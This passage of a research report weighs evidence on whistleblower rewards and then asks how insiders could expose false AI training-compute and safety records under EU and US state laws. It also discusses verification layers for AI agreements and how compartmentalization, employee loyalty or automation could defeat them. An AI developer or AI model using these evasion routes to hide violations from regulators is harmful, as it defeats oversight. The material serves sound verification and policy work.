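These replies are valid but incomplete, because lawyers choose cases by the expected fee, which can be a poor guide to the public interest. Suppose a lawyer takes a third of any award. If the SEC collects $2 million over a forged record and pays the whistleblower 30%, the lawyer earns $200,000, years later and only if the case succeeds. If the SEC collects $100 million over an accounting fraud and pays 20%, the lawyer earns $6.7 million. The lawyer will prefer the accounting fraud even if the forged record hides something more dangerous. The anonymity rule makes this worse for insiders in small teams, who are the easiest to identify and so most need a lawyer.

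Platt's complaint about secrecy is harder to answer. The SEC has good reasons to hide whistleblowers' names and the cases they helped with. It could still, without identifying anyone, publish how often tips succeed with and without a lawyer, and how often they succeed for lawyers who have brought many before. Those figures wouldn't fully separate the effect of a lawyer's skill from the strength of the case, but they would show how large the gap in success rates is.

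## Do rewards bring more fraud to light?

Rewards probably bring more fraud to light, but the measured effects are modest or rest on few cases. In one sample of large American companies, employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a reward, and 14% in other industries. When court rulings made rewards larger, the number of qui tam suits rose by about 7%. The SEC's program also seems to have led American companies to report their accounts more honestly. None of the main studies measures whether rewards expose false technical records, such as forged safety tests.

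The most useful studies of whether rewards bring more fraud to light compare people who could claim a reward with similar people who couldn't, or people offered larger rewards with people offered smaller ones. Large recoveries don't show that rewards caused the reports, because some whistleblowers, such as Dinesh Thakur at Ranbaxy, come forward without expecting a reward.

### Do more people report when they can earn more?

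Qui tam rewards are available only for exposing fraud on the government, so they matter more in health care, where Medicare and Medicaid pay many of the bills, than in most industries. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, used this difference to test whether money brings employees forward. They collected 216 alleged frauds that had led to shareholder suits between 1996 and 2004, all at American companies with more than $750 million in assets, and read about 800 news articles per case to find out who exposed each one. Someone other than the company's management or board exposed 152 of them. Of these, employees exposed 7 of the 17 health care frauds and 19 of the 135 others.

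A gap this large would rarely arise by chance, but it rests on very few cases. If health care employees had exposed fraud at the same rate as employees elsewhere, they would have exposed two or three of the 17 frauds instead of seven. The same executive, Donald McLendon, exposed two of the seven, at Columbia/HCA and Olsten. And a vice president who exposed fraud at HealthSouth, and who went to prison, seems to have been trying to limit his legal liability rather than to earn a reward.

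Health care could differ from other industries for reasons unrelated to money. Dyck and colleagues found that employees in regulated industries were no more likely to expose fraud than employees elsewhere, so regulation doesn't seem to explain the gap. Employees exposed more fraud in industries with fewer layers of management, but the health care effect remained after the researchers allowed for this. They could not rule out every difference. For example, a nurse who sees patients harmed may feel more obliged to speak up than an accountant who sees shareholders misled.

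They also found no sign that rewards encourage baseless accusations. They excluded as frivolous 13 of 30 health care suits, or 43% (the paper prints 36.7%, which seems to be an error), and 58% of suits in other industries. But these were shareholder suits, which pay no whistleblower reward, so they are weak evidence about the quality of qui tam claims.

Legal protection without a reward had no visible effect. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protected employees of public companies who reported fraud, but the share of frauds that employees exposed fell from 18% to 13% after the Act. The 13% represents only 5 of 38 cases, so the drop may be due to chance.

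Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, used a much larger sample of 5,138 qui tam suits from 1994 to 2012. They argue that three rulings in those years raised the money a relator could expect in some parts of the country but not in others. In 1994 the Ninth Circuit limited the government's power to block settlements in suits it had not joined, which made larger settlements easier to reach. In 2002 the Eighth Circuit held that damages could exceed the amount in the original complaint. The third ruling, in a 2007 case from Illinois, allowed penalties far greater than the damages.

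They compared the change in the affected courts with the change in the other courts over the same period. The affected courts received 6.9% more suits. The average court received 2.88 suits a year, so that is roughly one extra suit per court every five years.

The extra suits don't appear to have been weak. In the affected courts, the Justice Department's investigations lasted 36.5% longer, and the percentage of suits it joined and the percentage that settled each rose by about 3%. Officials may spend longer on a case because it is strong or because it is confusing, so the rise in settlements is better evidence of merit. But companies sometimes settle weak cases to avoid the cost of a trial.

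A relator can often choose where to sue a company that operates in several states, so the rulings may have moved suits between courts instead of creating new ones. Dey and colleagues found no drop in the unaffected courts, but a drop of about 1% across those courts would have accounted for the whole increase and been very hard to detect. Another weakness is that the first ruling changed who controls a settlement as well as how much it pays. For the third ruling, the paper cites a trial court's decision, which would not bind other courts, though it also describes a ruling on appeal.

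All of these courts already paid rewards, so the 7% is the effect of increasing them somewhat. Introducing rewards where none existed could have a much bigger effect.

### Cases with and without a whistleblower

Rewards are useful only if the people they attract help regulators. *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018) compared false financial reporting cases with and without an employee whistleblower. When a whistleblower was involved, companies and their employees paid higher penalties, guilty executives received longer prison sentences, and regulators began proceedings sooner.

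An earlier draft of the work, *The Impact of Whistleblowers on Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2015), shows how large these differences might be. It examined 1,133 enforcement actions from 1978 to 2012, of which 145 involved a whistleblower. In those 145, companies paid an average of $77 million more than in otherwise similar cases, employees paid $39 million more, and prison sentences were almost 22 months longer. Enforcement also took about ten months longer, so whistleblower cases may not finish sooner even if they start sooner.

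Whistleblowers may be more common in worse cases. Based on the totals in the draft, the average penalty was about $208 million with a whistleblower and $50 million without one, a gap of $158 million. After Call and colleagues controlled for the length and seriousness of the violation, the size of the company and many other factors, $116 million of the gap remained. Some of that could reflect aspects of seriousness they could not measure.

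Neither version tests rewards. The 2018 paper identified whistleblowers partly from 934 complaints by employees who said their employers had punished them for reporting financial misconduct. They filed these complaints between 2002 and 2010 under Sarbanes-Oxley, which offered no reward. The research is still relevant because all its cases concern false records. It indicates that an insider helps regulators punish a company for false accounts, but it does not show that money would persuade more insiders to come forward.

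### Do rewards deter fraud?

The SEC program's deterrent effect is hard to test because the program covered every American public company from the same date, leaving no obvious comparison group.

In *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, Berger and Lee used the shareholdings of state pension funds to form a comparison group. By 2010, 17 states and the District of Columbia had their own false claims acts broad enough to cover financial fraud. If the pension fund of one of these states owned shares in a company that lied in its accounts, an employee could claim a reward by arguing that the company had defrauded the state. Companies in which those funds had invested were therefore already exposed to paid whistleblowers when the SEC's program began in 2011, while for other companies the threat was new.

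The researchers measured the risk of fraud with the F-score, which uses a company's published accounts to estimate how likely it is to have manipulated them. After the SEC's program began, the estimated probability of fraud fell by 12% to 22% at the newly exposed companies, relative to the others. It also fell by 11.5% when companies first became exposed to a state act, and the effect was larger where the state offered whistleblowers more money. The link to reward size is the best reason to think that rewards caused the change, since a general crackdown on fraud would not obviously have a larger effect where rewards were larger.

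The F-score is only a proxy for fraud. It would fall if managers stopped falsifying accounts, but also if they switched to falsifications that the score doesn't detect. The comparison also assumes that managers knew a pension fund's investment had exposed them to a state law, and many probably didn't. But CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Whistleblower Provisions of Dodd-Frank Deter Aggressive Financial Reporting* (2018) describes research by Wiedman and Zhu that reached a similar conclusion about the SEC's program.

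Foreign companies seem to have reacted differently. *Whistleblowing and Regulatory Arbitrage in Labor* (Lin, Song and Wang, 2025) studied companies with headquarters abroad and operations in the United States from 2005 to 2015. It compared companies registered with the SEC, which were covered by the SEC's whistleblower program, with companies that were not registered. After the program began, the registered companies cut their American accounting staff by 7% relative to the others, while their other American staff and their American sales did not change significantly. They hired fewer accountants in the United States and more elsewhere, but kept their senior American accountants, who knew the most and could do the most damage if they left angry.

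The registered companies' financial reporting also got worse, according to the F-score and another accounting measure. Lin and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, and companies that choose to register with the SEC may differ from those that don't. But if Lin and colleagues are right, a reward can make records less reliable when a company can move the people who know about them out of the regulator's reach. Companies were more likely to move these people if their home country had no agreement to share information with American regulators.

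Deterrence is easier to measure in Medicare because the program records what it pays for. Leder-Luis's *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* examines four groups of successful whistleblower suits.

| Alleged fraud | Settlements | Medicare spending afterwards, relative to the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals manipulated cost figures to collect extra payments for expensive patients | Over $900 million | Fell sharply |
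| The maker of Botox promoted it for unapproved uses | $600 million | Did not fall |
| Hospitals admitted patients for a spine procedure that did not require a stay | $214 million | Fell |
| Hospitals admitted other patients unnecessarily | $172 million | Fell |

Leder-Luis estimated how much Medicare would have spent on the same care without the suits. For the first three groups, the estimate used other kinds of spending that had risen in a similar way, sometimes in different years, and that whistleblowers had not challenged. For the fourth, it used hospitals in states where nobody had sued over unnecessary admissions. The gap between actual spending and these comparisons over the next five years is the estimated saving, which came to $18.9 billion across the four groups, about ten times the $1.9 billion in settlements.

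These were among the largest successful cases, so the ratio won't hold for a typical qui tam suit, which recovers nothing. The whistleblowers also may not have caused most of the saving. The hospital company Tenet, the main defendant in the first group, received bad publicity over its extra payments days before the suit. The formula that hospitals had exploited applied only until 2004, and if officials would have changed it anyway, the suits caused less of the saving. The estimate also measures the effect of the suits, and relators might have filed some of them for a smaller reward.

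Leder-Luis left out falsification that doesn't show up in Medicare's payment data, so most forged test results would be excluded. The first group of suits does involve misleading reports to the government, but the false figures in those reports directly raised what Medicare paid.

The paper also explains why rewards reach some frauds and miss others. A relator and her lawyer will sue if

*p* × *s* × *R* > *C*,

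where *p* is their chance of winning, *s* is their share, *R* is the amount recovered and *C* is what the suit costs them. Suppose the engineer at the infusion pump company has a 30% chance of winning, a 20% share and costs of $500,000. If the government would recover $20 million, her expected reward is $1.2 million and she should sue. If it bought only a few pumps and would recover $2 million, she can expect $120,000 and should not. The pumps are equally dangerous in both cases, but the reward depends on the money already lost and not on the harm that her report would prevent.

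### How much fraud stays hidden?

A reward can expose more fraud only if existing checks miss some. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, to estimate how much those checks miss. After the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, and journalists and investors viewed these companies with suspicion. The added scrutiny exposed frauds that had started before the scandal and might otherwise have stayed hidden.

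Suppose close scrutiny exposed fraud at 3% of Andersen's former clients, while ordinary scrutiny exposed it at 1% of other companies. If fraud was equally common in the two groups, ordinary scrutiny caught at most a third of it, since even close scrutiny presumably missed some. The best estimate from the real figures was also one-third, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. On that basis, about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

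The main assumption is that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than anyone else's. Earlier research supports this despite the Enron scandal, finding that they had not needed to correct their accounts more often than similar companies. The detection rate also depends on how one defines fraud. It was 29% for securities fraud that auditors uncovered and 52% for accounting cases that the SEC pursued. Nearly all of these cases are allegations that companies settled, so some may have been honest mistakes.

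The estimate comes from years before the SEC's program, so it can't show how much fraud goes undetected now, but it does help put the deterrence results in proportion. If the SEC's rewards cut fraud by 17%, the middle of Berger and Lee's range, the share of large companies committing it in a given year would fall from about 10% to 8.3%. That reduction would be worthwhile, but most of the fraud would continue.

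The detection rate for false technical records may well be lower than one-third, because few outsiders ever look at a public company's test logs, whereas an outside auditor examines its accounts every year.

The research covers false records unevenly:

| Evidence | Does it test rewards? | Does it concern false records? |
|---|---|---|
| Employee reports in health care and other industries | Yes, indirectly | Partly: the companies had misled investors, but often about other misconduct |
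| Court rulings that raised rewards | Yes, larger against smaller | Mostly fraud on government health and defense programs, with no separate result for false records |
| Penalties with and without a whistleblower | No | Yes, financial reports |
| American companies' accounts after the SEC program | Yes | Yes, financial reports |
| Foreign companies' accountants after the SEC program | Yes | Yes, financial reports |
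| Medicare spending after whistleblower suits | No, it tests the suits | Only where the records affected payments |
| Arthur Andersen's former clients | No | Mostly financial reports |

The studies that test rewards for exposing false records all concern company accounts, and they measure whether companies kept more honest accounts rather than how many false ones insiders exposed. For forged test data, the best evidence is still individual cases such as Ranbaxy and MORSECORP.

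### Does money displace moral motives?

Some critics worry that paying whistleblowers will turn a moral duty into a transaction, and that people who would have reported out of conscience will stay silent if the reward is too small. Whistleblowers do seem to have strong moral motives. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied 30 well-known whistleblowers whose cases date from 1978 to 2020. At least 87% appeared to act partly for moral reasons, and money played a part in 27% of cases, although rewards were rarely available.

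These proportions probably make whistleblowers in general look better than they are. Beri and Baker drew their cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, which include few people whose reports failed or who asked to stay anonymous. Whistleblowers also have reason to describe their own motives generously, though Beri and Baker consulted other people's accounts to try to correct for this.

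People who are eligible for a reward can have moral motives too. In *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* (2010), Kesselheim and colleagues found that drug industry relators most often gave integrity, justice and altruism as their reasons. Only a few had set out to sue. Most of the others sued after their companies responded badly to their complaints.

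Dey and colleagues found that larger rewards produced more suits, which suggests that money didn't weaken people's moral motives enough to reduce the number of suits. But the relators in their sample could all claim rewards both before and after the rulings, so people who find payment distasteful may already have dropped out. The study therefore can't show what happens when a government first offers money.

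Rewards may also affect when people report. Scheetz and Wall asked office workers and managers how they would respond to frauds above and below the SEC's threshold for an award. Participants who knew about the awards appeared more inclined to delay reporting. In later interviews, some were confused about whether the $1 million threshold applied to the size of the fraud or to the sanctions, and someone who thinks it applies to the fraud has a reason to wait for a small fraud to grow.

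The interviewees were saying what they would do about an imaginary fraud, and real whistleblowers risk losing money if they wait. According to Leder-Luis, relators' lawyers say they file as soon as they can put together a good case. Even so, the interviews suggest that a program should explain its threshold clearly, since a misunderstanding could keep a false record in use for longer.

### Do rewards weaken internal reporting?

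Companies complain that rewards encourage employees to go straight to the government instead of reporting internally. A manager who hears about a forged test can have the test repeated the next day, while a government investigation may take years. Akin Gump's *Preventing Government Overpayments to Qui Tam Plaintiffs* argues that qui tam suits, which whistleblowers file on the government's behalf, undermine companies' compliance programs. It proposes limiting whistleblowers to 10% of the recovery if they sue without first reporting internally.

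The available evidence doesn't support the complaint that rewards discourage employees from reporting problems internally first. Dey and colleagues read the court documents for 1,335 suits by employees and found that 897 of the 1,666 whistleblowers (54%) had clearly reported the problem inside the company first. When rewards rose, the share of suits with an earlier internal report did not fall significantly. The confidence interval runs from a fall of 1.5 percentage points to a rise of 3.3 points, but the real uncertainty is probably larger because the percentages are very rough, with less than one such suit per court per year. Kesselheim and colleagues found that nearly all the company insiders among their drug industry relators had first tried to fix the problem internally.

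The pattern is similar at the SEC. Lin and colleagues cite agency figures showing that 75% of the insiders who contacted it in 2021 had already raised their concerns at work. The SEC encourages this by giving people who report internally first a 120-day grace period, so its experience may not carry over to a program without one.

Employees who went directly to the authorities did not bring worse cases. About 30% of their qui tam suits settled, compared with 25% of those that followed an internal report. Whistleblowers who reported internally said that the company had ignored them in 60% of cases and had opened an investigation in only 6%. The sample is one-sided, because an employee whose company fixes the problem has no reason to sue. Even so, a rule requiring internal reports first would have delayed many good cases and warned the companies.

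None of this research includes data on complaints that stayed inside companies. Rewards might discourage an employee from raising a minor problem with her supervisor because she hopes it will become a major one. If she never reported it anywhere, she would not appear in the data.

### The British debate

Britain's financial regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, rejected American-style rewards. In 2014 they told Parliament that there was no evidence that rewards increased the number or quality of reports. They argued that only a few whistleblowers would be paid, that rewards could undermine internal reporting, and that a program would be expensive to run. The economists Theo Nyreröd and Giancarlo Spagnolo later replied that research on the American programs did not support the main objections.

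The regulators' claim about evidence was too strong even in 2014, because the comparison between health care and other industries was already available. It looks weaker now that court rulings and company accounts support the same conclusion as that comparison. Their worry about internal reporting has little support. The SEC's figures show they were right that few people get paid, although a small chance of a large award may still persuade people to report. A program's cost depends heavily on how many poor tips it attracts.

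American agencies receive many more tips than their British counterparts, but this is poor evidence for rewards, though supporters often cite it. WilmerHale's *Rewarding Whistleblowers Will Only be Effective as Part of a Wider Package* (2024) compares over 26,000 tips to the SEC in its 2023 financial year with 250 to Britain's Serious Fraud Office. The SEC figure is well above the agency's own later count of whistleblower tips, which includes thousands from the two bulk submitters. The SEC also oversees the world's largest securities market, while the Serious Fraud Office takes on a small number of complex cases.

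In November 2025 Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs, introduced rewards of 15% to 30% of the tax it collects in large cases. It had previously paid smaller sums at its own discretion. A false tax return is a false regulatory record, and the authority was already receiving tips about tax evasion. If the authority publishes how many good tips it gets each year and what they reveal, researchers will be able to compare the reporting of false records before and after the larger rewards began.

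## Which AI training and compute records could be false, and who would know?

A company that trains a large AI model could misstate how much compute it used, which safety tests it ran or whether it followed its own safety rules. European Union law requires developers to record their training compute. California and New York use training compute to decide which developers their laws cover, but they don't require developers to report it. If a developer recorded a quarter of the true amount, many people would have seen evidence that the real figure was higher, including the engineers who ran the chips and the staff who paid for them. Few of those people would have seen the record, so most wouldn't know it was false.

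### The records the law requires

| Law | What it covers | Main records | Must the developer state training compute? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: notification | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP | Notice to the European Commission | Yes | In force and enforceable |
| EU AI Act: documentation | General-purpose models, usually above 10²³ FLOP | Technical description of the model and its training | Yes | In force and enforceable |
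| California's SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP | Safety framework, transparency reports, risk summaries | No | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP | Much the same, plus a statement of ownership | No | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| US chip export rules | Advanced AI chips | License applications | No | In force |

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties, such as safety testing and incident reporting, on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. *Article 52* of the Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that a model will reach it. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call for the amount of training compute in FLOP, to two significant figures, and a description of how the developer estimated it.

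Companies reserve chips well before a large run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before training starts and to monitor actual use during training. An honest developer will therefore have a forecast, running totals and a final figure. If a developer falsified only the final figure, it would conflict with the forecast and the running totals.

Developers must also keep technical documentation for general-purpose models, with some exceptions for open-source ones. It includes the training compute, training time and energy consumption, and these three figures must be consistent with one another. If the developer doesn't know the energy consumption, it may calculate it from the computing resources, so an error in the computing resources would carry over to the energy figure. A developer that claims to be under 10²⁵ FLOP sends no notice, so the Commission wouldn't see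 a false compute figure unless it asked for this documentation.

The European Commission can demand the documentation, and the developer is responsible if its answer is incorrect or misleading, according to the Commission's *Article 91*. The Commission sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A 2026 amendment postponed the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems. But the rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Andrš argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026) that the rules for general-purpose models may also cover models that a company never releases.

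California's SB 53, signed on September 29, 2025, is the first state law aimed specifically at the safety of the most advanced AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. They must also send the state an assessment of the risks from their internal use of their models, normally every three months. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, according to a California State Assembly analysis, so an honest mistake in a risk assessment is not a violation.

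New York's RAISE Act uses the same two thresholds, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. It also bans false statements about a developer's framework, with the same good-faith exception, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*.

Neither state requires developers to report training compute. The transparency report in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) covers matters such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. A developer that passed 10²⁶ FLOP and kept quiet about it would have missing records rather than false ones. (From October 2023 to January 2025, a presidential order did require developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP.)

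The state laws are more likely to produce false records about safety. Suppose a developer's framework promises to test whether each new model could help with biological weapons, and the company reports that it followed the framework when nobody ran the test. That report would be similar to the pump company's forged test log, and an insider could prove it false the same way, by showing that no test results exist. It would be much harder to prove that a developer lied when it called a risk low, because rating a risk is a matter of judgment.

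American export rules create records about chips rather than models. A company applying for a license to export advanced AI chips must tell the government who will receive them and for what use. Since November 19, 2026, the rules have also required licenses for chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A false application would misstate where the chips are going or who will use them.

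The accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary, so a company that exaggerates its progress under it hasn't falsified a legally required record. The exaggeration could still violate California's ban if it concerns catastrophic risk. Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is also voluntary, but developers who sign use it to meet duties they have whether or not they sign.

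### Two ways to calculate training compute

A developer can estimate training compute from the model's design or from the hardware that trained it. For large language models of the usual type, the Commission's design-based formula is

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*,

where *C* is the training compute in FLOP, *P* is the number of parameters (the values that the model learns) and *D* is the number of training tokens (the words and word fragments it learns from). The 6 comes from the work that the chips do for each token. They need about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

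The hardware-based formula is

*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*,

where *N* is the number of chips, *L* is the length of the run in seconds, *H* is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second and *U* is utilization, the percentage of the peak speed that the chips achieve on average.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The training compute is

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

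which is more than three times the European threshold. The developer uses 16,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and runs them at 40% utilization. Together they perform 6.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, so the run takes

(3.6 × 10²⁵) ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁸) = 5.6 million seconds, or about 65 days.

The company then records 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the threshold. A run of that size would take about 16 days on the same chips. An engineer who knows that the company used 16,000 chips for this model from the beginning of March until early May can contradict the record, even if she has never seen the parameter or token counts.

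The false total would also conflict with other facts:

| Fact | True value | Value that would fit 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, with the others unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the run | 65 days | 16 days |
| Number of chips | 16,000 | 4,000 |
| Utilization | 40% | 10% |
| Parameters | 400 billion | 100 billion |
| Training tokens | 15 trillion | 3.75 trillion |

Some of these would look strange even to an outsider. Training runs commonly achieve about 50% utilization, according to Baker, Kulp and colleagues' *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), so a regulator would probably ask why a leading developer reported only 10%. An honest developer should also get similar answers from the two formulas, so each can be used to check the other. Erben, Negele and colleagues list this agreement as one way to verify a declared run, alongside whistleblower protection and the monitoring of large computing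 clusters, in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a study for the Commission's research service.

Witnesses are less useful against a small lie. The Commission accepts estimates that are, in the developer's best judgment, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A report of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore be an honest estimate for a run that used up to 1.17 × 10²⁵, which would take about 21 days on these chips. The margin doesn't allow a developer to report a number it knows is wrong. But if the true figure is 10% above the threshold and the reported one is 10% below it, an insider who knows only how long the run lasted can't tell whether the developer lied or made a poor estimate. The insider would need other evidence, such as a message in which a manager asks for a lower number.

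### Honest disputes over what counts

Two honest people can disagree about the size of a training run because they count different things. Under the Commission's general rule, developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. This includes the main training run, later fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data (training material produced by another model). It excludes safety tests, the training of a "parent" model whose outputs are used to train a smaller one, and experiments that only informed the researchers.

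Some of these distinctions are hard to apply. If a developer generates 100 synthetic samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, but if an experiment in generating synthetic data fails and the developer discards all the results, none of the compute counts. A developer that discarded nearly everything could argue in good faith that the experiment had failed and that it had merely kept a few of the results.

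An insider can also accuse a company in good faith and be wrong. To save memory, developers often have their chips discard intermediate results and recalculate them later, and the Commission's guidelines leave this repeated work out of the count. If the chips repeat every forward pass (the calculation that produces a prediction), they perform about eight operations per parameter and token instead of six. An engineer who counted every operation would get 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a run that the company had correctly reported as 9 × 10²⁴.

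The rules may also change. The Commission's draft guidelines suggested 10²² FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose, but the final version, published about three months later, uses 10²³ (Orrick, *EU Commission*, 2025). The guidelines don't bind developers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act. By October 2026, the Commission had not yet asked Europe's standards bodies to write technical standards for general-purpose models, according to European Parliament Research.

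A developer's written method helps to distinguish a disagreement over assumptions from a lie. The Commission expects developers to document their assumptions, so a company that states that it left out some synthetic data has taken a position that officials can reject, but a company that records a 65-day run as a 16-day run has misstated a fact. As in the MORSECORP case, the best evidence is a plain fact that the company itself recorded elsewhere, such as a date, chip count or token count.

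### Who sees the evidence

Baker and colleagues list who would know about different violations of AI rules. If a company makes a false statement about a declared project, the researchers and engineers who worked on it would know, as would the executives and managers who ordered or coordinated the lie. If the company never declared the computing, the staff who manage the cluster would also know. If the whole data center is secret, construction and maintenance workers, chip and energy suppliers, and finance, procurement and legal staff could know too.

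Applied to the 65-day run, these groups hold different pieces of the evidence:

| People | What they see | What they may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers who operate the cluster | Dates, number of chips, utilization | What the company told the regulator |
| Researchers who designed the model | Parameters and training tokens | What the company told the regulator |
| Finance staff | Payments for chips or rented computing | Which model the payments were for |
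| Cloud provider, if the developer rents its chips | Hours of chip use | What the customer did with the chips |
| Power supplier | Electricity use | Anything about the model |
| Legal and compliance staff | The record itself | Whether the engineers' figures are right |

The bills would differ a lot. On 16,000 chips, a 65-day run takes 25 million chip-hours and a 16-day run takes about 6 million. At $2 per chip-hour, the price Baker and colleagues use for a leading Nvidia chip, the longer run costs about $50 million and the shorter one about $12.5 million. If each chip and its share of the cooling draws 1.4 kilowatts, the power company supplies 35 million kilowatt-hours for the longer run and about 9 million for the shorter one.

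But the bills are weaker evidence than they look, because a cluster rarely sits idle. If the developer had trained this model for 16 days and used the same chips for other work during the next 49, the power company would have seen the same demand as if the training had lasted all 65 days. The engineers who scheduled the jobs would know which happened. Suppliers' records are therefore more useful for confirming a tip than for finding a false record without one.

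The staff who know the truth often don't see the record. A cluster engineer may know how long a training run lasted without knowing that her company had to report it, or that it reported only a quarter of the true amount. A compliance officer may file a false figure believing that it is correct. In most of the earlier cases, the whistleblower knew both the truth and what the record said. Kevin Berich, for example, was responsible for the systems that MORSECORP's false score described. At an AI company, perhaps only a few managers would know both, and they are the most likely to have taken part in the lie.

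A large number of witnesses doesn't guarantee a report either. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in the papers on three models and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. The companies define contributors differently, and the lists probably leave out data center workers and suppliers. These are large groups, but many people also knew about Ranbaxy's fabricated data, and very few of them went to a regulator.

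### Whistleblowers as one of six layers

Regulators currently have few other ways to check a compute figure. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang write in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that enforcement relies on self-reporting because there is no working technical method for verifying training, and they propose to develop one. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists whistleblower protections as one of four ways to check developers' claims, along with audits, software and hardware.

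Baker and colleagues give the most detailed account of how whistleblowers would fit in. They studied how countries could verify an international agreement on AI, and they drew on 18 expert interviews. They propose six layers of verification, each of which could detect violations largely independently of the others:

| Layer | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Security features built into AI chips | Unsolved technical problems, and the chips may come from an untrusted supplier |
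| Devices that intercept data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors that measure, for example, the chips' power use | Unsolved technical problems and limited precision |
| Whistleblower programs | Depend on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Depend on how well those people can lie |
| Intelligence gathering by governments | More hostile, and hard for other countries to check |

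Whistleblower programs have been described as relatively simple and "implementation-ready," while the chip-based and sensor-based layers still need substantial research. Insiders would also strengthen the technical layers, because a company would need engineers to fool a power sensor, and any of them could report it.

Their design addresses the problem that employees don't see the record. The company would let employees check the declarations about their own work on a computer that both sides supervise. The inspectors would meet employees in a building that the inspectors had secured. The company would have to send many relevant employees there regularly, for visits of equal length, so that a visit wouldn't identify anyone as a whistleblower. A cluster engineer could then read that her run had supposedly taken 16 days and tell the inspectors that this was wrong, without handing over any code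 or other secrets.

Baker and colleagues doubt that this would work against a determined opponent, who might have "sufficient compartmentalization and employee loyalty for all accomplices to lie." They suggest financial rewards, training and a culture that supports whistleblowers, but say it is unclear whether these would overcome a major effort to keep staff separated and loyal.

The doubt is strongest for the case they studied, in which a government may be hiding the violation and can watch or threaten its own citizens. A private company has less power over its employees, who can resign, join a competitor and talk to a lawyer. The company can easily restrict who sees a filing, but it would struggle to stop its engineers from noticing that 16,000 chips had worked on the same model for two months. So compartmentalization is more likely to hide the false record from people who know the truth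 than to hide the truth, and showing those people the record would remove much of the company's protection.

Loyalty is harder to overcome, because it also affects people who have all the facts. An employee who believes that her company is more careful than its competitors and that the threshold is arbitrary may see a false figure as a harmless way around a bad rule.

### Does automation leave fewer witnesses?

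Baker and colleagues acknowledge that automation could make whistleblower programs less effective by reducing the number of people who work on a model. This is already a realistic possibility, since AI now writes most of the code at the leading developers. But people other than programmers also witness training runs.

A simple calculation shows why numbers matter. Suppose 287 people could each expose a false figure, and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is

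1 − 0.98²⁸⁷ = 99.7%.

If automation cuts the group to 30 people, the chance falls to 45%. But colleagues don't decide independently, because they share managers, fears and loyalties. A large group is therefore less likely to produce a witness than the calculation implies, and shrinking the group may reduce that likelihood by less.

Automation would also change who the witnesses are. Baker and colleagues expect that even if AI could do all the engineering, people could still lead the organization, oversee AI systems, and build and maintain data centers. Most of the researchers who know the parameter and token counts might be gone, but the people who see the chips and the bills would stay. The remaining witnesses would know less about which model the chips were training, so a regulator would have to combine evidence from several of them.

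Baker and colleagues also suggest that the law could require developers to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. A company could omit or remove that training, but the people who chose to do so would then be witnesses.

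## Would any existing reward program pay for a tip about false AI records?

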